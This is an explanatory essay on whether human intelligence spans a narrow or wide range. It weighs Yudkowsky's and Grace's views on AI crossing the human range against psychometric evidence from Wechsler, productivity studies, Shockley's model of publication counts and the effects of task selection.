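# Is human intelligence a narrow band or a broad spectrum? Task selection, learning ability and current skill

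## What does it mean to call the human range narrow or wide?

The human range is the distance between the weakest and the strongest people in a stated group, on a stated measure of abilities such as reasoning, memory, learning and problem solving. Psychologists have studied differences in these abilities for more than a century, mostly to compare people with one another. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) separately dispute the size of the whole range. Some think that all human minds sit close together on the scale of possible intelligence, and others think that the gap between an ordinary person and a great physicist takes up a large part of that scale.

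### Two drawings of one line

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, contrasted two scales of intelligence in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), and people on both sides of the debate still refer to them. The first, which he attributes to everyday life, runs from the "village idiot" on the left to Albert Einstein on the right. The second, which he prefers, places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two almost side by side, and continues right towards minds that nobody has built. He writes that the distance between the idiot and Einstein is "tiny, in the space of brain designs", because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's advantage may come down to minor genetic differences. By the same measure, the gap between the village idiot and the chimpanzee is far larger.

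Yudkowsky recalls that Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein belonged far off to the right. The essay also has a third line, for a habit that Carl Shulman had noticed among some academics, who seem to space everything evenly: mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, "transhuman" (a person enhanced beyond present human limits), and then Einstein.

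All of these drawings assume that every mind can be placed on a single line. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, criticizes this assumption, which it calls the linear model of intelligence. A mind that is far better than people at arithmetic and far worse at driving has no obvious place on the line until someone decides how much each skill should count.

The drawing matters mainly for what people conclude from it about AI. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes a well-known version of the argument. Observers watch an "AI arrow" creep past mice and chimpanzees and still think the machines are dumb because they cannot speak fluently or write science papers. Then the arrow crosses the "tiny gap from infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein" in about a month. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*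 (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrated the argument with hypothetical dates. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, a forecaster using the everyday line would expect it to reach the average person's level in 2040 and Einstein's in 2050. On Yudkowsky's line, it might match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the same story in a talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), comparing AI to a train that "doesn't stop at Humanville Station". In his version, AI needs many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. A few moments later it passes Ed Witten, a leading string theorist.

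Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, took the opposite view in January 2015. She wrote in *The range of human intelligence* that the range "seems large relative to the space below it" when measured by performance on tasks that people care about. Part of her evidence was the slow improvement of game-playing programs. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she also rejected the inference that AI will progress quickly because human brains are similar.

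### Three yardsticks

Yudkowsky and Grace are measuring different things, and they are comparing the human range with different things as well.

When Grace calls the human range "large", she is talking about performance, meaning the result that a person or system gets on a task at a given moment, such as games won, problems solved or accidents at the wheel. She compares the range with the distance between total failure and the best people. AI Impacts leaves open how much room there is above the best people. Yudkowsky looks at that upper part of the scale, where he puts "Jupiter Brains", imaginary computers the size of a planet. A reader could accept both descriptions. On an invented scale from 0 to 1,000,000, with people between 10 and 200, the human range would fill 95% of the space below the best human and about 0.02% of the whole scale. AI Impacts concedes that nobody has a general measure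 of performance that makes sense across all possible minds, and falls back on what it calls an "intuitive spectrum".

Yudkowsky's "tiny" refers to differences in brain design, but it is unclear which differences to count. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Comparing brains by their list of parts would therefore place mice close to Einstein too. Placing them far apart requires a finer measure, such as the number of neurons or the pattern of their connections, and each measure could give different distances among animals and people.

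Bostrom's talk runs into the same difficulty. He compares Witten with Kanzi, a bonobo who mastered 200 word-symbols, and calls their brains "basically the same thing". He argues that the differences between them cannot be very complicated, since only 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor. Yet he later allows "even more years of really, really hard work" for AI to get from the level of a chimpanzee to that of a village idiot. If a small difference in design guaranteed quick progress, that step should be quick too.

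The distance Bostrom's train travels represents a third quantity, the effort needed to build a machine that spans the gap. One could measure it in years of research, money or computing power. AI Impacts cares most about this quantity but has no formal unit for it either. It proposes comparing the effort of getting from the weakest human level to the strongest with the effort of getting from a rock to a mouse, or from a mouse to a human.

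The argument for a fast crossing of the human range is that people's brains differ little, so whoever can build the weaker mind needs little extra work to build the stronger one, and the crossing therefore takes little time. Grace denies that the extra work has to be small. The conclusion about time also assumes that the pace of work stays roughly steady. Time is effort divided by pace, so AI can cross a wide gap quickly if the pace picks up, for instance because AI systems begin to improve themselves. A short crossing would therefore be weak evidence that the gap was small, and a long one weak evidence that it was large, unless one also knew the pace of work.

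### Which people, and which ability

The size of the range depends on who is included. If one counts everyone, the range on most tasks extends down to complete failure because, as AI Impacts notes, some people are in a coma and will fail at almost anything. AI Impacts has no data on how people are distributed above that point, but its impression is that they fill the whole range between complete incapacity and the world champion. Counting only healthy adults raises the lowest level of performance on a task like recognising a cat, but barely changes it for proving a theorem. Practitioners, the people who work in a field, include few of the lowest performers because they chose the subject, got through the training and kept the job.

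The label "village idiot" does not make clear which of these groups Yudkowsky means, and Einstein represents the very top of one profession. The comparison therefore runs from the bottom of one group to the top of another. The range among physicists, or among healthy adults, is smaller on the same scale.

A score can also reflect more than one ability. Current skill is what a person or system can do now. Learning ability is how much new skill they gain from a given amount of experience. A retired club player may beat a gifted child at chess this year but lose to her in later years, because he has more skill now and she learns faster. Matthew Barnett argues in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) that the dispute over the human range comes partly from confusing the two.

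People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use the general factor, or *g*, to describe what scores on different tests statistically have in common. Because researchers calculate *g* from differences between people, it leaves out whatever all people share. If everyone improved on every test by the same amount, the differences between people would not change, and neither would *g*.

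In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) separates *g* from the general intelligence that all humans share and lizards lack, and compares *g* to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". The distinction is correct, but the statistics behind *g* cannot show that the differences between people are small. They measure neither those differences nor the intelligence humans share in a unit that would also apply to lizards.

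### Kinds of scale

The width of the human range would be easier to judge if intelligence could be measured like height in millimetres, which has equal steps and a true zero. Most mental measurements lack at least one of these.

A marathon illustrates each kind of scale. The order in which the runners finish is a rank scale, which doesn't show whether the gap between first and second was a second or an hour. The clock time at which each runner finishes is an interval scale. Its steps are equal, so the gap between 10:00 and 11:00 is the same as the gap between 11:00 and 12:00. But 12:00 is not "1.2 times" 10:00, because the clock's zero, midnight, has nothing to do with the race. The time since the start is a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero, and is the only one of these scales on which "twice as much" is meaningful. If the race started at 8:00, the runner who finished at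 12:00 took twice as long as the one who finished at 10:00.

Test makers build IQ scores from ranks, although the scores look like an interval scale. They give a test to a large sample of people, work out what share of the sample (usually people of the same age) each result beats, and assign scores that form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of people scores about 115, someone who does better than 97.7% scores 130, and someone who does better than 99.9% scores about 146.

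IQ scores are scaled by convention to have a standard deviation of 15 points, whether the best person in the sample solved a hundred times as many problems as the worst or only slightly more. So an IQ range of 60 to 160 doesn't show whether people are far apart or close together. The scale also doesn't extend to other minds. A mouse has no IQ, and by the bell curve an IQ of 200 belongs to about one person in 76 billion, several times the number of people alive.

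Even on a scale with a true zero, distances can be compared as differences or as ratios, and the two can give opposite answers. Slate Star Codex illustrates this with the encephalization quotient, which relates an animal's brain size to its body size. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. In ratios, the step from mouse to chimpanzee is fivefold and the step from chimpanzee to human threefold, which puts chimpanzees nearer to humans. In differences, the steps are 2 and 5, which puts chimpanzees nearer to mice. Alexander writes that he does not know which to use. The numbers alone cannot settle it, because the answer depends on whether an extra unit of the quotient adds the same amount of ability everywhere or multiplies it.

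### Odds as a ruler

Test designers and chess federations have a way round part of this problem, which is to measure ability by the odds of success. They give each person an ability $a$ and each task a difficulty $d$, in the same units, and set the probability $p$ that the person succeeds to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. A person whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With an ability one unit above the difficulty, the person succeeds 73% of the time, and with two units, 88%. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, work out to $e^{a-d}$, so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, for a weak person and a strong one alike. That is the sense in which the steps on this log-odds scale are equal. The scale has no true zero, though. Add ten units to every ability and every difficulty, and all the predictions stay the same.

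The Elo rating in chess is a log-odds scale with the opponent in the place of the task. A player with rating $R_A$ who meets a player with rating $R_B$ has an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A player rated 2400 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91, against a player rated 2000. A 400-point lead therefore means expected odds of ten to one. AI Impacts puts human ratings between about 800 for a beginner and 2800 for the world champion. That gap is five steps of 400 points, and the odds multiply by ten at each step, so the formula gives the champion odds of 100,000 to one against a beginner. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, estimates one standard deviation of chess performance at about 300 points, enough for the stronger player to score roughly 85%.

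The odds of a hundred thousand to one, which make the range look very wide, are an extrapolation, since nobody runs matches of that length between champions and beginners. They also depend on what counts as one contest. If two players are one unit apart on the log-odds scale (about 174 Elo points), the stronger wins 73% of games, ignoring draws. In best-of-three matches, the stronger player wins 82% of the time, so ratings based on matches would put the two about 266 points apart. Longer contests reduce the role of luck and widen the rating gap between the same players, which is one reason why 500 points in chess and 500 points in another game need not represent the same difference in skill. Elo also has no true zero, so a rating of 2800 does not make a champion three and a half times as good as a beginner rated 800.

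## How far apart are people on measures with a true zero?

Some abilities can be measured in units with a true zero, such as seconds, digits remembered or papers published, so it makes sense to say that one person does twice as much as another. For *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, gathered as many of these measurements as he could find. He concluded that, for most abilities, the most and least able people differ by a factor of roughly two or three.

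### Wechsler's ratios

Wechsler found about ninety usable data sets, each covering between 200 and nearly 100,000 people. Some measured the body, such as weight or pulse rate, and others measured abilities, such as sorting cards or remembering a list. In each set, he ranked every thousand people from lowest to highest and divided the 999th person's figure by the 2nd person's. He left out the first and last because a single measurement error there could decide the result. He avoided the standard deviation because few of the data sets followed a bell curve.

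William Stephenson, reviewing *The Range of Human Capacities* in 1936, listed some of the ratios:

| Measure | 999th person ÷ 2nd person |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Substitution test (learning to swap symbols using a key) | 3.81 |

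The ratios between people's scores are small, and they tend to be larger for more complex abilities. Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than is usually believed. He thought that even a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight advantage leads to an enormous difference in what they produce.

Wechsler used "capacity" as a synonym for ability, meaning something close to current skill. Eric Turkheimer points out in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* that the word more naturally means a maximum, like the number of suitcases a car trunk could hold. Ability is more like the number of suitcases in the trunk now. So Wechsler's ratios mostly compare what people could do on the day of the test, after whatever practice they had already done.

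Two entries in the table don't belong there. Zero on a household thermometer is an arbitrary point, so a ratio of two body temperatures means nothing. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the ratio would be below 1.01.

The IQ entry is wrong for a similar reason. Testers at the time divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. *A Clinical Demonstration of Superior Children* describes a girl aged six years and two months who did as well as an average child of ten years and three months, which gave her an IQ of 166. Ages have a true zero, but a mental age only ranks a child against other children. Nobody had shown that a ten-year-old has twice as much intelligence as a five-year-old.

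Modern IQ scores start from ranks, so the ratio between two people's scores depends only on their ranks and the average and standard deviation that the test makers choose. With the usual 100 and 15, the 2nd-lowest person in a thousand scores about 57 and the 2nd-highest about 143, a ratio of 2.5. With an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same people would score 212 and 788, a ratio of 3.7. An IQ of 160 therefore does not mean that someone is 1.6 times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100. According to *IQ classification*, 160 is the highest score that most tests report, and it means the person did better than about 99.997% of people.

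Even on measures with a true zero, the ratio between two people depends on which quantity is measured. AI Impacts notes that people's heights commonly differ by a factor of about 1.5. If two such people had the same proportions, the taller would weigh 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as much as the shorter. This may partly explain why body weight has a much larger ratio in Wechsler's table than neck circumference, which is a length.

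Wechsler's cut-off also leaves out the most extreme people. About eight million people alive today would rank above the 999th person in a thousand, and Einstein presumably ranked that high. If the logarithms of card-sorting speeds follow a bell curve, a ratio of 2.5 at Wechsler's cut-off becomes about 4.5 between the slowest and the fastest person in a million. Recruiters had also already screened some of his groups. His height data, for example, came from 96,239 American soldiers, and the army turned away very short men.

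### The trouble with test scores

Stephenson liked Wechsler's conclusion, and thought that far more people could become good mathematicians or physicists than dared to try. But he doubted that the data supported it, because a different kind of measure gave a much larger ratio. University College London gave an intelligence test to about 400 students each year, and by his account the 2nd person in a thousand scored 50 and the 999th scored 400, a ratio of 8, or "nearer 10.0 than 2.0" as he put it. He thought that either a wider group of people or a longer examination with more questions would raise the ratio into the hundreds.

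He was right that the design of the test determines the ratio, but a longer exam affects it less than he thought. Suppose all the questions are equally hard, and a fast student needs 18 seconds for each while a slow one needs 144. In two hours they answer 400 and 50 questions. In four hours, if the questions don't run out, they answer 800 and 100. The difference has doubled, but the ratio is still 8.

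Changing the number of questions has a bigger effect. If the test has only 100 questions, the fast student finishes in half an hour with 100 points, the slow one still gets 50 in two hours, and the ratio falls to 2. Stephenson's test also had a time limit on each question, which can change the ratio by any amount. With a limit of 100 seconds, the slow student scores zero however long the test lasts. With a limit of 150 seconds, both students answer every question they are shown and tie.

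Ratios of test scores can also mislead because someone can score zero with an ability well above zero. AI Impacts mentions a sitting of the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for university students in the United States and Canada, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The ratio between those scores is infinite, but the students who scored zero could certainly do mathematics.

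### Memory, vocabulary and speed

Measures with natural units avoid some of these problems. One is digit span, the number of digits that a person can repeat in order after hearing them once. The psychologist George Miller (1956) put the usual adult span at seven "plus or minus two". Very few healthy adults fall below four, or get beyond ten without special training. Ten is 2.5 times four, the same ratio as Wechsler's figure for card sorting. The girl with an IQ of 166 could repeat five digits, about as many as an ordinary seven-year-old, so on this measure she was barely ahead of her age.

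Vocabulary gives a similar ratio. In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Marc Brysbaert and colleagues (2016) estimated that an average 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows 42,000 words, counting "run", "runs" and "ran" as one. The lowest 5% knew 27,000 and the highest 5% knew 52,000, a ratio of 1.9. They counted a word as known if the person recognised it, which is an easy standard. People differ much more in how many words they can define or use. If we leave out 20,000 common words that everyone knows, the same two groups know 7,000 and 32,000 of the rest, a ratio of 4.6.

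Reaction time has the clearest unit of the three. David Woods and colleagues (2015) asked 1,469 adults to press a button as soon as they saw a signal, and the average response took 231 milliseconds. About 18 of those milliseconds were equipment delays, which must be subtracted for the scale to have a true zero. Averages for healthy adults range from roughly 180 to 320 milliseconds, a ratio of about 1.8.

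Part of that time is unavoidable, because signals have to travel through the eye, the nerves and the muscles. Athletics officials treat a sprinter who moves within 100 milliseconds of the gun as having guessed. Subtracting those 100 milliseconds from everybody's time leaves the fast person with 80 and the slow person with 220, which raises the ratio from 1.8 to 2.75. The right ratio depends on whether the question is about people's total response time or only the part that can vary.

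On simple abilities with natural units, the weakest and strongest healthy adults usually differ by a factor of two or three, and perhaps five after subtracting what everyone shares. These tasks take only seconds or minutes, though, and the differences look larger when one counts what people produce over months or years at work.

### Output at work

The most careful figures for ordinary jobs come from Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*. They found that the standard deviation of workers' output was about 19% of the average worker's output in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. The figures were considerably larger for sales jobs, which they treated separately.

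Hunter and colleagues also corrected for measurement error and range restriction, which earlier studies had not done. Measurement error exaggerates differences between workers, because someone who happens to have a good week looks like a better worker. Differences also look too small when employers have already turned away many weak applicants, who never appear in the data. This is range restriction.

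To compare these figures with Wechsler's, one has to assume a shape for the distribution. An ordinary bell curve doesn't work, because with a standard deviation of 48% it would give about 2% of workers an output below zero. A lognormal distribution avoids this. In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, so output can never be negative and a few people produce far more than the average. On that assumption the percentages translate into these ratios:

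| Complexity of the job | Standard deviation, as a share of average output | 84th person in a hundred ÷ 16th | 999th person in a thousand ÷ 2nd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Medium | 32% | 1.9 | 6 |
| High | 48% | 2.5 | 14 |

The figure for simple jobs is in line with Wechsler's. In complex jobs, the gap at his cut-off is several times wider, although a worker at the 84th percentile produces only two and a half times as much as one at the 16th.

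People in the software industry often say that the best programmers are ten times as productive as the worst, a claim that AI Impacts reports as debated. Much of the debate goes back to an experiment by Harold Sackman, W. J. Erikson and E. E. Grant (1968), who timed twelve experienced programmers and found that the slowest took 28 times as long as the fastest to debug one program. That figure compares the two extremes of a very small group, and it mixes programmers who worked directly at a terminal with others who had to submit their programs and wait for the results.

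Lutz Prechelt (1999) went through a larger collection of experiments and compared typical members of the slowest and fastest quarters. The slow quarter usually took two to three times as long, and rarely more than four times.

Those results are closer than they look. If working times are lognormal and the slowest quarter takes 2.5 times as long as the fastest quarter, then the second-slowest person in a thousand takes about ten times as long as the second-fastest. A tenfold gap between the very best and the very worst programmers is therefore plausible, but the gap between the very best and an ordinary programmer would be closer to threefold.

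The largest differences are in scientific research. William Shockley counted the papers published by staff at Los Alamos, Brookhaven and other laboratories. His *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) reported that some people "create new science" at least fifty times as fast as others. He noted that people differ much less in how fast they run a mile or speak.

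The pattern has held up in much larger data sets. *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter by Dashun Wang and Albert-László Barabási, shows that a lognormal curve fits the publication counts of more than three million authors between 1969 and 2004. The chapter also describes a study of 15 million scientists, in which fewer than 1% published every year from 1996 to 2011. Those scientists were named on 41.7% of all the papers.

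Wang and Barabási illustrate Shockley's contrast with sport using the 100 metres at the 2016 Olympics, which Usain Bolt won in 9.81 seconds, ahead of runners who took 9.89 and 9.91. Everyone in an Olympic final is already one of the fastest people in the world, while the publication data include nearly everyone who ever wrote a paper, so the right comparison is between Bolt and an ordinary person. AI Impacts puts the fastest runners at about twice the speed of mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times over a mile. These gaps are still much smaller than the fiftyfold gap in publications, so the contrast holds, but it is weaker than the Olympic times suggest.

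Pay varied much less among the same researchers. The best-paid earned only 50% to 100% more than their colleagues, and Shockley concluded that laboratories could employ their most productive researchers cheaply. Another possible explanation is that managers didn't believe fifty times as many papers were worth fifty times as much.

### How long is the tail?

Some researchers think very large differences are normal in most kinds of work. In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), O'Boyle and Aguinis collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and measured performance by counts such as publications, award nominations, votes and home runs. They concluded that individual performance follows a power law.

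A power law has a longer tail than a bell curve or a lognormal curve. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found one in the publication records of 6,891 chemists, where the number of chemists with $N$ papers was roughly proportional to $1/N^2$. For every 100 chemists with one paper, there would be 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. On such a curve the range depends on the size of the group. A group ten times as large would have a top producer with about ten times the output, until working hours limited how much one person could produce.

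The evidence for this is weaker than the large sample makes it seem. O'Boyle and Aguinis's largest study covered 490,185 researchers who had published in the top five journals of their fields between January 2000 and June 2009. Everyone had at least one paper and the average was just under two, so most people were at the lowest possible value, and a symmetrical bell curve could not fit. The power law fit far better in all 54 fields, but that mostly shows how badly the bell curve fit. *Leaky Pipelines*, a page by the writer Gwern Branwen, notes that people who fit power laws don't always compare them carefully with lognormal curves, which sometimes fit better.

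James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that the way a study measures performance can by itself produce a long tail. This happens when researchers count rare successes, include only people who have already succeeded, or compare people who had very unequal opportunities. With measures that avoid these problems, they found distributions much closer to a bell curve.

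Aguinis later moved away from the power law. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared how well several distributions fit 229 samples, including bank tellers, grocery checkers and film directors. Distributions with an exponential tail fit best in about three quarters of the samples. Very high outputs become rare much faster in these distributions than under a power law. So a few people do produce much more than the rest in many jobs, but the gap between top and bottom is probably fairly stable in size.

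### Small advantages multiplied

Shockley had an explanation for how people with fairly similar abilities could end up with very different numbers of papers. He split the work of publishing into eight steps. A researcher has to think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, make good use of criticism, submit the paper, and persist with any changes that the journal wants. Failure at any step means no paper. If a researcher gets past step $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the steps don't affect one another, the number of papers $N$ is proportional to the product:

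$$N \propto p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_8$$

Suppose an ordinary researcher has a 70% chance of getting past each of the eight steps. About 6% of their projects become papers (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058). A colleague who is 1.3 times as likely to succeed at each step has a 91% chance at each, and about 47% of her projects become papers (0.91⁸ ≈ 0.47). From the same number of projects, she publishes about 8.2 times as many papers (1.3⁸ ≈ 8.2).

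The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* recounts Shockley's own example, in which a person 50% better than average at each step would be 2,460% more productive.

This effect is limited because no probability can exceed 1. If ordinary researchers already succeeded at each step 95% of the time, nobody could succeed 1.3 times as often. The argument works only if people often fail at the steps, or if the abilities affect speed as well as success.

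It also matters a lot whether the same people are good at every step. The Incidental Economist, a blog on health research, notes that a person's chance of finishing a paper is always lower than their chance of completing their worst step. If the eight skills are unrelated, about 83% of people will be in the bottom fifth on at least one of them, so very few will have an advantage in all eight.

Wechsler's ratio makes it possible to work out how much this matters. Suppose that each of $n$ abilities is lognormal, and that the 999th person in a thousand has $R$ times as much of it as the 2nd. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The spread of a sum of $n$ unrelated quantities grows with $\sqrt{n}$, whereas if the same people lead on every one of them, it grows with $n$. The ratio for the whole product is therefore

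$$R^{\sqrt{n}} \text{ if the abilities are unrelated, and } R^{\,n} \text{ if they go together perfectly.}$$

With eight abilities and $R = 2.5$ (Wechsler's figure for card sorting), the ratio is about 13 if the abilities are unrelated and about 1,500 if they are perfectly correlated. Real abilities probably fall in between, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If the logarithms of each pair of abilities correlate at 0.3, the ratio is about 96. The ratio of 13 is close to the 14 for complex jobs in the table above, but this isn't strong evidence, because a suitable number of abilities would give almost any ratio.

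The calculation shows that Wechsler and Shockley could both be right, because the same group of people can differ by a factor of 2.5 on each ability and by a factor of fifty in published papers. The human range would then look narrow when one measures the separate abilities and wide when one measures the finished work.

### Luck and accumulated advantage

Luck, as well as multiplied abilities, can produce a long tail. In laboratories like the ones Shockley studied, more than a third of the staff typically published nothing in four years. Luck can produce that result even without differences in ability. If everyone were equally good and published one paper every four years on average, with random timing, 37% would have no papers in any given four years and about 2% would have four or more. This kind of luck can't explain the most prolific people, though, since only about one person in nine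 million would write ten or more in that time.

Accumulated advantage can explain the high output of the most productive researchers. A researcher with a few successful papers finds it easier to get grants, students and invitations, and these lead to more papers. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have are given more. Several people who commented on the blog post about Shockley suggested it as an alternative to the eight steps.

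To see how strong the effect could be, suppose that a group of researchers all have the same ability and one paper each, and that every paper on a person's record adds the same amount to their chance of publishing another. By the time the average researcher has ten papers, one in ten still has only one, and about one in a thousand has more than 65. If earlier papers had no effect on the chance of publishing another, and the average were still ten, the luckiest person in a thousand would have about 21. People of identical ability can therefore differ more than fiftyfold in publications, so a gap that large isn't enough to show a difference in ability.

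The way people count output can widen the gap. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021) points out that citations could be very unequal even if scientific ability were not, for instance if everyone cites the paper that already has the most citations. A popular author can sell one book any number of times with no extra work, and its readers will make the next book sell better. Co-authorship also raises paper counts. Wang and Barabási mention laboratory technicians whose names appear on more than a hundred papers, sometimes as many as a thousand, though few people would credit them with the ideas.

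Charles Schwartz argues in *Research Productivity and Publication Output* that intellectual traits, education, institutional support and available time do not help explain why some scholars publish more than others. But universities have already selected these scholars for intellectual ability, and this range restriction would hide much of the effect of ability even if it mattered a great deal in the wider population.

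These problems affect the data on ordinary jobs less. Processing a lot of forms on Monday doesn't make it easier for a clerk to get forms on Tuesday, and Hunter and colleagues corrected for measurement error, which removes much of the luck. Their estimates are therefore better evidence about ability than publication counts, and at Wechsler's cut-off they imply gaps of about 3 to 14 times.

*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, 2018) measured part of the feedback directly in science. It compared young researchers in the Netherlands who had applied for the same grant and received almost identical scores. Those just above the cut-off, who won the grant, collected more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it. A factor of two is far less than fifty, but it came from a single decision early in a career,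 and most careers involve many such decisions.

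## How does the choice of tasks change the size of the differences?

People differ by a factor of about two in how many digits they can repeat and by a factor of as much as fifty in how many papers they publish. So how wide the human range looks depends partly on who picks the tasks and why. A task selection effect is a distortion in the apparent size of the differences between people, caused by the choice of tasks. These effects can make people look further apart or closer together than they would on a broader set of tasks.

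### Two people, three tasks

Suppose that Anna has an ability of +1 on the log-odds scale and Ben has an ability of −1. On this scale, the gap between a person's ability and a task's difficulty fixes the odds of success. They try an easy task, a medium one and a hard one:

| Difficulty of the task | Anna succeeds | Ben succeeds | Anna's successes ÷ Ben's | Ben's failures ÷ Anna's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
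| −5 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.02 | about 7 |
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| +5 | 1.8% | 0.25% | about 7 | 1.02 |

Neither Anna's ability nor Ben's changes from row to row. Measured by number of successes, they look nearly identical on the easy task, but Anna looks seven times as good as Ben on the hard one.

The last column shows the opposite pattern. On the easy task, Ben fails seven times as often as Anna, which matters a lot if the task is landing a plane. Similarly, almost every driver completes almost every trip safely, so people compare drivers by their accidents. Scott Alexander used driving as his example of an everyday skill with a wide human range. In 2017, it seemed to him that self-driving cars had stalled at a level between the worst drivers and the best, as he wrote in Slate Star Codex. The worst and best drivers would be almost indistinguishable if they were measured by the share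 of trips they complete safely.

There is a limit to how much a hard task can exaggerate. Anna's odds of success are $e^2$, or 7.4, times Ben's on every task. The ratio of their success rates, $p_A$ and $p_B$, is

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{2} \times \frac{1-p_A}{1-p_B}$$

The last fraction is always below 1, because Anna fails less often than Ben. So however hard the task, she never succeeds more than 7.4 times as often as he does. A large ratio therefore sets a minimum for the gap in ability. If one person succeeds a hundred times as often as another at single attempts, they must be at least 4.6 units apart at that kind of task.

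The size of the gap depends on the kind of task, though. Suppose a project succeeds only if ten tasks of difficulty 0 all go right. Anna then finishes 4.4% of her projects and Ben about 0.0002%, a ratio of 22,000. Someone who treated the whole project as one task would place them ten units apart instead of two. Shockley used the same multiplication to explain publication counts.

### Tests that spread people out, and tests that don't

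Publishers of school tests choose questions that separate children from one another. The testing specialist W. James Popham described the process in *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality* (1999), written for ASCD, an association of educators. Publishers want to rank each child against a national sample, often with only 40 to 50 questions in a subject. If a share $p$ of the children get a question right, it adds $p(1-p)$ by itself to the variance of the scores. That is 0.25 when half the children get it right, 0.09 when 90% do, and nothing when they all do. Publishers therefore usually drop any question that 80% or more of children answer correctly.

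The choice of tasks has a large effect on the ratios between people's scores. On a test of 100 questions, 50 of which every child gets right, a weak student might score 60 and a strong one 90, a ratio of 1.5. If the publisher removes the 50 easy questions, the same students score 10 and 40, a ratio of 4.

Removing questions that everybody fails leaves the ratio between the two students' scores unchanged, because those questions add nothing to anyone's score. But it hides how much room there is above the best student. If the original test had contained another 100 impossible questions, the gap between the two students would have covered 15% of the scale instead of 30%. Yudkowsky's drawing is about this room above the best people, which ordinary tests leave out.

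Popham thought that the tests ranked children very well, but he objected to using the scores to judge schools. Teachers stress the most important material, children learn it, and publishers then drop the questions about it. Some of the remaining questions depend on what children learn at home. One reminds eleven-year-olds that a fruit always contains seeds, and asks which of orange, pumpkin, apple and celery is not a fruit. A child whose family never buys celery is at a disadvantage. Popham also cites a 1983 Michigan State University study that compared five mathematics tests with four widely used textbooks and found that the textbooks did not adequately cover between 50% and 80% of what the tests measured. So part of the spread in scores comes from publishers' choice of questions, and part of that reflects which children had met the material before.

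Experimental psychologists usually want tasks on which people differ little, because they study mechanisms that all people share. The psychologist Lee Cronbach wrote that they found differences between individuals "an annoyance rather than a challenge". In the well-known Stroop effect, for example, people take longer to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. Nearly everyone shows the effect, so it is easy to reproduce. *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* discusses the possibility that tasks like this became popular because people differ little on them.

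Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested seven of these popular tasks. Groups of students did them twice, three weeks apart, and the researchers checked whether each task ranked the students in the same way both times. They calculated

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{error variance} + \text{variance between sessions}}$$

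A task on which people barely differ gets a low figure even if the measurement is precise.

In one of the tasks, the flanker task, students report which way an arrow points while other arrows around it point the same way or the opposite way. In the first group, students' speed when the arrows agreed had a reliability of 0.74. Psychologists normally use the extra time a student needs when the arrows conflict, which had a reliability of only 0.40. Ignoring any change between sessions, these reliabilities imply that students differed with a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds in their speed when the arrows agreed, but only about 12 milliseconds in the extra time.

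The subtraction causes most of this. Subtracting 100 milliseconds from everyone's reaction time, to remove the unavoidable part, makes people look further apart. Subtracting each person's own time on the easy trials removes most of the difference between them.

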